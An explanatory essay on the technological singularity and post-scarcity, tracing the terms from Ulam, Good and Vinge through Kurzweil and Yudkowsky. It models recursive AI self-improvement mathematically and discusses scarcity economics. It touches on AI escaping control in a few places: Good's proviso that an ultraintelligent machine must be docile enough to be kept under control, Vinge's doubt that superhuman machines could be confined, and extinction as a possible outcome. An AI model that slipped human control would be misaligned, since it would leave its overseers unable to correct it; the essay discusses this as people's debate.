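# The Singularity and Post-Scarcity: What Each Term Means and Whether Either Has Arrived

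## What is being confused when people speak of the singularity and post-scarcity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence grows so fast, or so far beyond human intelligence, that life changes sharply. Post-scarcity is a hypothetical condition in which goods are so plentiful, and take so little work to make, that they cost little or nothing. Writers on technology often mention the two together because they reason that very capable machines would make goods plentiful.

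Neither term has a settled meaning. Writers on post-scarcity differ over which goods it covers and for whom. The singularity has no agreed, measurable threshold and no set date, as Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. This is how Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, could say in December 2026 that it was near, after Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had reported in July, in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that he thought it had arrived.

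The same looseness turns up in ordinary conversation. Suppose one friend thinks the singularity is here, because a program on her phone writes better code than she does, and another thinks it isn't, because he still has to pay rent. They don't dispute each other's facts, but she is using the word for what machines can do, and he is using it for what he can get without having to earn it. Neither has mentioned how much the economy produces, which connects the two.

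### Capability, output and access

Machine capability, economic output and personal access are separate quantities, measured in different ways. Researchers test capability by giving machines tasks. Statisticians add up output in tonnes, dwellings or money. Access is what a person can actually obtain through income, gifts, or entitlements such as a pension or a place in a public hospital. Household surveys are the usual way to measure it.

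Capability, output and access can change independently. Suppose a machine designs a drug that cures a common disease. Capability has risen, but output has not, because nobody has run the trials or built a factory. Some years later a factory makes ten million doses a year, and output has risen too. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for the drug, and who cannot afford it alone, still has no access to it. A second factory built to the same design would raise output without any advance in capability, and a government that bought unsold doses and gave them away would raise access without changing capability or output.

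Public statements often switch between these quantities within a sentence or two. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and, a few lines later, that people still die of disease. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and added that with both of them, and with good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". The qualifications "theoretically" and "good governance" matter because clever machines would still have to produce finished goods, and those goods would still have to reach the people who need them.

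Superintelligence refers only to capability. A superintelligent machine far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual work. Pocket calculators and chess programs do not qualify, because each outperforms people at only one kind of task. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI systems that improve AI systems, quotes I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine", which also compares the machine's intellectual activities with those of the cleverest person. Neither definition mentions factories, wages or prices, so a superintelligent machine could satisfy both while proving theorems in a laboratory and adding nothing to the world's supply of goods.

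### Scarcity, shortage and cost

In everyday speech, a thing is scarce when there is little of it. Economists use the word more broadly, for the need to give up one thing to have another. Econlib's introductory guide *Scarcity* applies it to limits on goods, time and people's abilities. If packing a torch leaves a hiker no room for extra snack bars, space in the pack is scarce, even if the pack is larger than other hikers' packs.

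The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. Economic Futures' *Concept of Choice and Opportunity Cost*, a British teaching page, gives the example of a shopper with £5 who is considering a £3 box of shortbread. The price is £3, but the opportunity cost is whatever the shopper would most have liked to do with that £3 instead. Countries face opportunity costs too. In the standard textbook illustration, which Econlib's *Guns or Butter, Cannabis or Wine, and Other Choices* recalls from Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, a country that makes more guns makes less butter. Even free things have an opportunity cost, because using them takes time.

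*What Scarcity Is and Isn't*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that if scarcity means having to choose, it is hard to see how any invention could end it. Its example is Captain Picard of *Star Trek*, who owns a machine that makes as much tea as he likes but must still decide what to do with his evening. One reader objected that an old textbook defined scarcity by unlimited wants and limited resources, with choice as a consequence. Another pointed out that a person with no unmet wants could leave a shelf empty without giving anything up. The most important objection in practice was that choosing between feeding yourself and feeding your children is different from choosing between cake and ravioli, even if economic theory describes both in the same terms.

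People would still have to make choices if production were abundant, as the essay argues, but the readers are right that most people who hope for post-scarcity only want certain needs to stop competing with one another. Ending all scarcity in the economist's sense would require unlimited time as well as goods. The term therefore makes sense only if it specifies which goods would be available, and to whom, at little or no cost or labour.

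A shortage is much narrower than scarcity, and exists only when people want to buy more of a good than sellers offer at the going price. Economic Futures' *Scarcity vs Shortages* describes scarcity as permanent and a shortage as temporary and correctable by the market, although a shortage may last for years where a law holds the price down. Suppose a chemist has 100 boxes of face masks at £5 and 150 customers who each want one at that price. The shortage is 50 boxes. If the chemist raises the price to £8 and 50 customers drop out, the shortage ends. Masks are still scarce, because the chemist has no more of them than before and 50 people who wanted a box go without.

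The friend with rent to pay may live in a city with no shortage of flats, in the sense that anyone willing and able to pay the going rent can find one. Markets end shortages partly by pricing people out, so the absence of a shortage is poor evidence that everyone has access.

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit of a good. A novelist may spend two years on a book and the publisher may spend thousands on editing it, but once the file exists, another electronic copy costs almost nothing. Another printed copy requires paper, ink and postage, and another flat requires land, materials and months of labour. Predictions of abundance are mostly about marginal cost. If machines do the work, producing another unit requires no wages, and if machines also build the machines, it requires little besides energy and raw materials.

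A low marginal cost does not guarantee a low price. The publisher of the electronic book can charge £10 for a copy that costs a penny to deliver, because copyright keeps others from selling it for less. People may also want more than the thing that has become cheap. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) argues that if machines could make nearly everything at very low marginal cost, scarcity would remain but take a different form. Its main example is Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, then decided this had been a mistake and went back to hiring more baristas per store, because it had concluded that customers cared about hospitality as well as coffee. One firm's change of strategy is weak evidence about a whole economy, but it shows that making a product cheaper to produce need not make the service around it cheaper.

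### The curve behind the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an expression stops behaving normally. For example, 1/*x* has no value at *x* = 0. The word entered discussions of growth because some growth curves contain such a point, though others, including exponential curves, do not.

An exponential such as 2^*t* doubles with every unit of time and grows forever, but its value on any date is finite. By contrast, a curve such as 1/(*T* − *t*) grows past every finite number before the date *T*. With *T* set at 10, the two compare as follows.

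| Time *t* | 2^*t* | 1/(10 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 512 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 1,017 | 100 |
| 9.999 | 1,023 | 1,000 |
| 9.9999 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | no value |

The exponential is far ahead of 1/(10 − *t*) for nearly the whole period, including at *t* = 9, and is overtaken only in the last thousandth of a time unit before *t* = 10. Beyond *t* = 10, the exponential keeps growing and reaches about a million at *t* = 20, whereas 1/(10 − *t*) becomes negative, which is impossible for a population or a quantity of goods.

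The difference depends on how strongly a quantity's current size feeds its further growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* covers both cases with a single equation, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, in which *A* is the growing quantity, *k* is a positive constant and *r* sets the strength of the feedback. When *r* is exactly 1, the quantity grows by the same percentage in every period, so growth is exponential. When *r* is greater than 1, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, and *A* goes to infinity at a finite date. The curve in the table has *k* = 1 and *r* = 2. Its first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before *t* = 10, so infinitely many occur before then.

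Growth can also be faster than any exponential and still be finite at every point in time. The double exponential 2^(2^*t*) takes the values 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 at times 0 to 4, and by *t* = 10 it has 309 digits. Evidence that something is growing exponentially, or even faster, is therefore not yet evidence of a singularity in the mathematical sense.

The best-known attempt to fit a 1/(*T* − *t*) curve to real-world data used human population. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues took 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years and found that growth had accelerated roughly along such a curve. The population was then doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under their formula the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by the end of 2025,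 and the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. That margin extends to 2032, but the curve, which gave fairly accurate projections into the 1980s, began to go wrong around 1993. World population was about 3 billion when the paper appeared and is a little over 8 billion now, so it has not doubled twice in 66 years. People had begun to have fewer children, which the formula did not allow for. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* discusses accelerating growth as a model of long-run economic history, and finds that the same kind of curve, carried forward, also goes to infinity in finite time.

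No physical quantity can follow such a curve to its end, because there cannot be infinitely many people or tonnes of steel. Something the equation leaves out must limit growth first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and compares the singularities in growth models to those in physics, which physicists often read as signs of where a theory breaks down. The curve may still describe a long stretch of history well, just as the population formula did. But "singularity" literally describes only the equation. Applied to the world, it is a metaphor, whether the speaker means a steep rise in machine intelligence, a jump in economic growth or a future that nobody can foresee.

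The shape of a curve showing capability depends on the units chosen. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. But the scale is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength have grown exponentially. General intelligence has no agreed scale, so a sharp upward bend in a chart of AI progress may partly reflect the choice of vertical axis. That choice matters less when counting flats, or the people who have one.

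How did "singularity", a term for machine intelligence, come to be associated with a promise of abundance? How could machines that improve machines make goods cheap, and how much faster would an economy have to grow to justify a separate name for the change? Which goods would have to be nearly free, and for whom, before scarcity had ended in any useful sense? Does the world already produce enough of those goods? Which of these changes, if any, had happened by December 2026?

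## How did a word about machine intelligence come to promise abundance?

The word "singularity" first entered discussions of technology in the 1950s, with no promise of abundance. Writers added that promise later, mostly between 1986 and 2013, drawing on a theory of molecule-sized factories, a long fall in the price of computing and a good deal of science fiction. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularized the word, even expected a glut of riches if the singularity did not happen.

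### Von Neumann's conversation and Vinge's essay

Histories of the term "singularity" usually start with one sentence about John von Neumann, the mathematician whose basic design for electronic computers is still in use. After he died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that together these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

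Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word, and the passage does not mention thinking machines or plentiful goods. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. The exact wording deserves only modest weight because Ulam (1957), in a letter of 30 December 1957 to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, described the first draft as written in haste to meet a deadline. Von Neumann never wrote about the idea, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter on believers in the singularity.

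The machine intelligence part of the idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge combined that idea with Ulam's word when he wrote of a "technological singularity" in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. In his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, the characters wake in the far future to find that civilisation has vanished, probably because it went through a singularity.

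Vinge (1993) made his fullest statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent by itself, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

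Vinge based his forecast mainly on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades and which three of the four routes needed. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain, and most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed. Vinge also reported the dissenting view that a single neuron may compute far more than most researchers believed. If so, the hardware of the day might be ten billion times too weak, and the singularity might never come. If it was never going to come, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

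Vinge explained why superhuman intelligence would matter so much by comparing it with the rise of humans. Animals adapt to a problem at about the speed of natural selection, while people can try out solutions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals, and they could work on creating even smarter minds. Vinge called this a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had run into this problem first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not imagine. This is the prediction limit, also called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes.

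Vinge wrote only a few lines about the economy. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work as the singularity approached, until the truly productive jobs belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He thought the old predictions of mass technological unemployment would finally come true. He predicted riches for a future without superhuman intelligence, which he called the essence of the singularity. People would then get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

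Vinge took the idea behind that phrase from the biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* predicted comfort and an end to progress. Vinge thought that a world of very powerful computers that never "woke up" would look much like Stent's. He could also imagine a golden age after the singularity, with continued progress and lives of almost any length. But he presented this as the most one could hope for, and listed human extinction among the other possibilities.

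### Kurzweil and the falling price of computing

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word another meaning in his bestselling book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and so deeply, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He called it "neither utopian nor dystopian". He attributed it to what he named the law of accelerating returns, by which progress is exponential because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He expected it to culminate in a merger of human brains with machines, which he dated to 2045. Kurzweil accepted that growth would stay finite throughout, but it would be so steep that it would look like a break to people who had not merged with machines, and only to them.

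Kurzweil says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, an assumption that greatly shortens his forecasts. In a dispute he recounts, a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed, if progress continued at the current rate, but concluded that with the doubling it would take 25 years. Ten years at twice the current rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to a hundred years of progress. If the doubling continued to 2100, one century would yield about 20,000 years of progress. This count is generous because it applies each doubling from the first day of its decade. If the rate rose smoothly, the hundred years of progress would take about 30 years, and the century would yield about 15,000.

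But progress has no agreed unit, and Kurzweil's evidence for the doubling consists largely of charts of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, that come closer and closer together. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that such a chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. The objection is sound, because the gap between one milestone and the next is roughly proportional to how long ago the milestone occurred. Events spaced this way follow the 1/(*T* − *t*) curve described earlier, with *T* set to the day someone draws the chart. A historian in 1900 who remembered recent inventions better than old ones could have drawn a similar chart that ended in 1900.

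Kurzweil bases his case for abundance on falling prices. On the question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*, an imaginary interviewer asks whether the singularity would create the ultimate "digital divide". He replies that information technologies fall in price by 50 per cent a year, and that this rate will increase. He says the rich buy a new technology while it is expensive and works badly, but it later becomes cheap and works well, and is eventually "almost free". His examples are mobile phones, the cost of reading one base pair of DNA (ten dollars in 1990, about a penny by 2005) and AIDS drugs, which had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to about a hundred in poor countries.

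He then extended the rule to everything else, predicting that in the 2020s cheap table-top devices would rearrange the molecules of inexpensive raw materials to make almost any product. A chair or a shirt would then be mostly information, so its price would fall as computing prices do, and everyone would have "great wealth at their disposal".

This extension is the weakest part of the argument. Making another chair would still take energy and raw materials, unlike copying a file, and nobody had built a table-top factory of this kind by December 2026. The AIDS drugs became cheap largely because generic manufacturers sold copies without the patent holders' mark-up, which widened access without any advance in computing.

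Even computing prices have fallen more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel to his book, reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. If prices had halved every year for 18 years, the factor would have been about 260,000. Prices fell by close to 40 per cent a year, faster than for almost any other good in history but slower than the annual halving that Kurzweil had expected to speed up.

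In both books, plenty comes before the singularity. On the 2005 page, the interviewer hears that tiny robots will overcome pollution and poverty and asks whether that is the singularity. Kurzweil answers, "No, that's just the precursor." In the sequel, technology brings "enormous material abundance", people then turn to the frailties of their bodies, and they merge with AI around 2045. Kurzweil's own summary of the sequel, *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, makes abundance and the merger separate points. In it, he expects renewable sources to meet all energy needs by the early 2030s. Cheap power would make salt water drinkable and run indoor farms, and 3D printers would build houses. *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), a review of the book in Nautilus, quotes his prediction that in the 2030s a standard of living now considered luxurious will be fairly cheap.

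This leaves open who would receive the goods. Kurzweil rejects the worry that wealthy elites would hoard them, and David Honigmann, who reviewed the sequel for *The Spectator*, found him "a master of all sciences except politics". Readers also tend to lose track of the order of events. *Machines of Loving Grace*, in its account of Kurzweil's views, places the end of poverty, disease and want after the singularity.

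### Three schools without a promise of plenty

By 2007 people were using the word in so many ways that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the uses into three schools of thought. Each has a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
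| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than new gadgets alone could make it | Only an equally smart mind could predict a superhuman one, so what follows is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence arrives quickly | Good, Yudkowsky |

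The core claims support one another, and a person can believe all of them. If technology speeds up its own progress, people will develop technology that improves minds sooner. Better minds will then speed up technology, including the technology for improving minds. A world shaped by such minds is likely to be strange.

Yudkowsky uses Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to show why the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends the curve to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, the forecast is worthless because it amounts to guessing what a superior mind will do. The strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that the forecast is far too slow, because the curve reflects the pace of human engineers, and the later designers would think at the speed of transistors.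 These two claims also conflict with each other, since predicting that intelligence will surge until it nears physical limits means predicting something about a period that is supposed to be unpredictable.

The claims fit into the three schools more easily than the people who make them. Vinge used a hardware curve to date the arrival of superhuman intelligence and called an "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, so his essay contains parts of all three. Kurzweil also compares the singularity to an event horizon, but says people can reason about what lies beyond it, as physicists reason about the inside of black holes. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term, although Vinge's essay quotes Ulam's 1958 sentence.

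Abundance is not one of the three schools, and it is also absent from the Alignment Forum's reference entry on the singularity, which uses the same division. Yudkowsky requires a school of thought to have premises and a conclusion. He rejects an older definition, the moment when technology develops fastest, because nothing follows from it. By that standard, abundance could be a conclusion drawn from one of the schools, but only with further premises about factories, energy and ownership.

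The strong event-horizon claim rules out forecasting abundance, because it holds that nothing after the singularity can be predicted. A weaker version allows some predictions. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor suggests that people might be like ants beside superhuman minds and still predict some of their behaviour. Someone who cannot guess a chess program's next move can still be fairly sure that it will win. But that confidence depends on knowing the program's goal, and a forecast of abundance requires similar knowledge of the aims of the machines or their owners.

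### How writers attached abundance to the singularity

For machine intelligence to bring abundance, some machine has to make the goods. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed one in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His "assembler" would build objects by putting molecules in place, given instructions, energy and raw materials. Because an assembler could also build more assemblers, the first might cost a fortune and later ones very little. This idea, which became known as molecular manufacturing, could make goods cheap whether or not anyone builds a superhuman mind, though Drexler still expected some things to remain scarce.

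Vinge cited Drexler's book in 1993, but mainly to dispute Drexler's view that people could safely confine superhuman machines. In 2005, Kurzweil became the first of the major writers on the singularity discussed here to make abundance part of the argument. He attributes the "radical wealth creation" he expects to nanotechnology and strong AI together, and his table-top factories serve the same purpose as Drexler's assemblers.

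Science fiction imagined limitless goods long before the promises of a post-scarcity singularity. In Frederik Pohl's *The Midas Plague* (1954), factories produce so much that consuming it all becomes a burden that falls on the poor. In Ralph Williams's *Business as Usual, During Alterations* (1958), strangers give humanity a device that duplicates any object, including itself. A department-store manager responds by marking everything down by 90 per cent, then refuses cash and hands out credit cards. Neither plot requires a machine that thinks better than people do. The stories resemble the later promises, but they are not evidence that one idea came from the other.

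The same goes for the best-known fictional case, Iain M. Banks's Culture, a civilisation of plenty without money, where superintelligent machines called Minds manage everything. Banks published the first Culture novel in 1987, six years before Vinge's essay, and he presents a settled society in stories that don't centre on runaway machine intelligence, though readers often take the Culture as a picture of life after the singularity. Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003) is closer to Drexler. Free energy and "universal assemblers" have ended material want, and people use reputation as currency for the few things that remain scarce.

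Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) explicitly joins the two ideas by following the creation of a post-scarcity economy through a singularity, but it doesn't make the result attractive. According to *Post-Scarcity Economy*, a page on the volunteer-written website TV Tropes, the novel's superintelligences trade in "Economics 2.0", which no human mind can understand or enter, and end up consuming one another. Another novelist, Ken MacLeod, is credited with the mocking phrase "the rapture of the nerds", which refers to the evangelical Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Doctorow and Stross used the phrase as the title of a joint novel in 2012.

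Outside fiction, the two ideas came together at Singularity University, a training organisation in California that Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in 2008. Four years later, Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler published *Abundance*, which argued that technology could provide plenty for more than nine billion people within a generation, by about 2035. The technologies it described included water purifiers, genetically engineered crops, vertical farms and cultured meat, none of which requires a superintelligent machine. Diamandis's connection to Kurzweil is well documented, and his praise appears on the cover of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel to *The Singularity Is Near*. The ideas themselves are much more loosely linked, because the plenty that *Abundance* predicts could arrive without a singularity, and a singularity would not guarantee it.

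The pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia equated the two terms most plainly. In *Singularity Defined and Refined* (2013), the blogger complained that Singularity University used the word "singularity" for any "dramatic technological change", which led people to believe that the singularity had already happened. The blogger proposed a replacement: "Post-Scarcity is a clearer way to define the Singularity." The blogger argued that a lack of intelligence causes every other kind of scarcity, and that because technology is a form of intelligence, an explosion of intelligence would be an explosion of resources.

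The first step is false as a general rule. More intelligence might find a cure for a disease, but it would not create more land in the centre of Paris, and some patients go without cures that already exist. The blogger also rejected the prediction limit, and instead compared the singularity to a "naked" one in physics, which has no event horizon. That is at least consistent, since someone who accepted the limit could not promise a utopia beyond it.

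One blogger's definition probably had little influence, but TV Tropes, a far more popular site, also equates the two terms. Its post-scarcity page opens with "The Singularity has arrived!" and explains that practically anyone can now have practically anything for practically nothing. The tone is joking, and the page also warns of bad physics and lists things that no machine could make plentiful, such as front-row seats at a concert. Volunteers have edited the page over the years, so the line has no obvious date or author. Still, a reader who first met the two terms there would think that one implied the other.

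### Prophecy, promotion or hypothesis

Some critics take a sociological view, focusing more on what the word does for the people who use it than on what it means. In their reading, talk of the singularity works as prophecy because it announces a transforming event, dates it within the audience's lifetime and promises an end to want and death. Vinge noticed the resemblance himself in the afterword to his 1986 novel, where he called it an ironic accident that religious interest in transcendental events should grow as the year 2000 approached, alongside what he considered objective evidence for a singularity.

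Much of the material for this reading comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, which opens with Kurzweil's plan to re-create his dead father from fifty boxes of papers, DNA from the grave and people's memories of him. He says the loss first drew him to the subject. In 2024 he told a festival audience that some of them would "absolutely" live to five hundred. His record is mixed. He predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. He also claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, but it did not. He has put his accuracy at 86 per cent, though some independent estimates are much lower.

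The economist John Quiggin's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) reposts his sceptical 2005 review of Kurzweil. The review refers to "the prophets of the Singularity" and recalls how bloggers made fun of them. One, Daniel Davies, predicted that all of Kurzweil's forecasts would come true and that everyone would also have a pony. Quiggin's more serious complaint was that progress had been very fast in computing but slow almost everywhere else. His copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one by steamship. Advocates replied that slow transport would not matter because nanotechnology would let people assemble goods wherever they wanted them, but this defends one forecast with another, which can be done in response to any objection.

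Calling the promise of abundance promotion is a different criticism from calling it prophecy. Quiggin notes in his 2026 introduction that companies have put large sums into data centres and need demand for computing to grow fast enough to earn the money back. A promise of abundance helps anyone raising such sums, which is a good reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

Yudkowsky had already answered the charge of prophecy in 2007. He called "geek religion" an unwanted fourth meaning of the word, invented by people who hadn't come across any of the three theses. A loosely used word can still name a real hypothesis, and people's motives for repeating it don't settle whether it is true. Vinge gave a range of years and described what failure would look like, and Kurzweil's price forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong. The philosopher David Chalmers has analysed the case for an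 intelligence explosion premise by premise in an academic journal, according to the Alignment Forum's entry.

Even Quiggin treats the matter as a question of fact. He wrote in November 2026 that if superintelligent agents became a reality, AI would grow fast enough to take over the economy. He found it "a bit more plausible" that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, but he thought nobody could tell for sure.

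The charge of prophecy therefore applies most strongly to the version that promises abundance. Good and Vinge at least described how one machine might lead to a better one. Kurzweil's account of how better machines would lead to cheap goods depends on a table-top factory that does not exist, and the slogans that followed included no explanation.

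## How would an intelligence explosion work, and would it make goods plentiful?

An intelligence explosion would happen if AI systems improved AI faster than further improvements became harder to find. Whether this condition holds can partly be measured, and most central estimates are close to the threshold. Making goods plentiful would require much more than an intelligence explosion.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's reconstruction

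Good's best-known statement of the idea dates from 1965, but he had already sketched it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

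Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to use vast networks of artificial neurons. His argument for what would follow has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
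4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*).

The first step is a definition and the second is hard to deny. The third is plausible, since a machine that is better at design than its designers should be able to improve on their work. The fourth doesn't follow from the other three, because the gains could shrink. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the next gain is 5 per cent, and each later gain is half the one before. Even an endless series of these machines would never get more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good also assumes that a machine able to design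 a better one would do so.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divides the argument into premises so that anyone who rejects it has to say which one is wrong. He distinguishes human-level AI from "AI+", which is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++", which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that human-level AI will exist within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning as long as nothing such as war, a lack of resources or a decision to stop prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities.

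Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. For the second premise, he argues that people will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can extend to produce greater intelligence, such as machine learning. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible in this way because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

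The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The shrinking series above violates it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, written after 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers calls the thesis the key issue and regrets that no commentator concentrated on it. He also repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" trains even better teachers, who train better ones still, until there is a teaching explosion. Few people expect one, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains set a limit. Anyone who argues that machines will produce an intelligence explosion needs some reason to think that AI design is different.

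Chalmers had supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing's advantage in design ability was fairly small, he argued, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that one case from the earliest days of computing, before the easy discoveries had been used up, cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing a computer. Both objections are sound. They leave the thesis unsupported but do not show that it is false, so the remaining question is how quickly returns diminish.

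### A model of the feedback

A small model makes the question precise. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of computers, and let *R* be the amount of research that goes into improving it. The model assumes that

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *R*^*a* / *S*^*b*

where *k* is a positive constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra research speeds up progress. If *a* is 1, twice the research gives twice the growth rate, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

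With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows whenever *b* is above zero. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, each doubling of *S* takes 1.74 times as long as the one before. A laboratory can keep up the pace only by adding researchers.

If AI does the research, improving the software also increases the amount of research. Suppose *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(*a* − *b*), so progress accelerates when *a* is greater than *b* and slows when *a* is less than *b*. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the last. With *a* = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the results are as follows.

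| | *b* = 0.8 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| First ten doublings together | 70 months | 120 months | 295 months |
| All doublings together | 93 months | no finite total | no finite total |

For *b* = 0.8, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 12/(1 − 0.8706) months, or about 93. This is the curve d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r* from the discussion of mathematical singularities, with *r* = 1 + *a* − *b* = 1.2. For *b* = 1.25, the software still improves without limit, but a thousandfold gain takes about 25 years, compared with a little under six for *b* = 0.8.

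An older and more dramatic version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles every two years of work, as experienced by the researchers. Once AI systems do the work, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four. In the model, this is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives the 1/(*T* − *t*) curve described earlier. Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021 and later marked the essay obsolete.

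### What the estimates show

Researchers can estimate whether *a* exceeds *b* without knowing either number. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so *a*/*b* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software quality doubles every 12 months and research effort every 15, the ratio is 1.25. This ratio, usually called the returns to research, is the number of times quality doubles each time effort doubles. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, calls this division "naive" and suitable for rough estimates.

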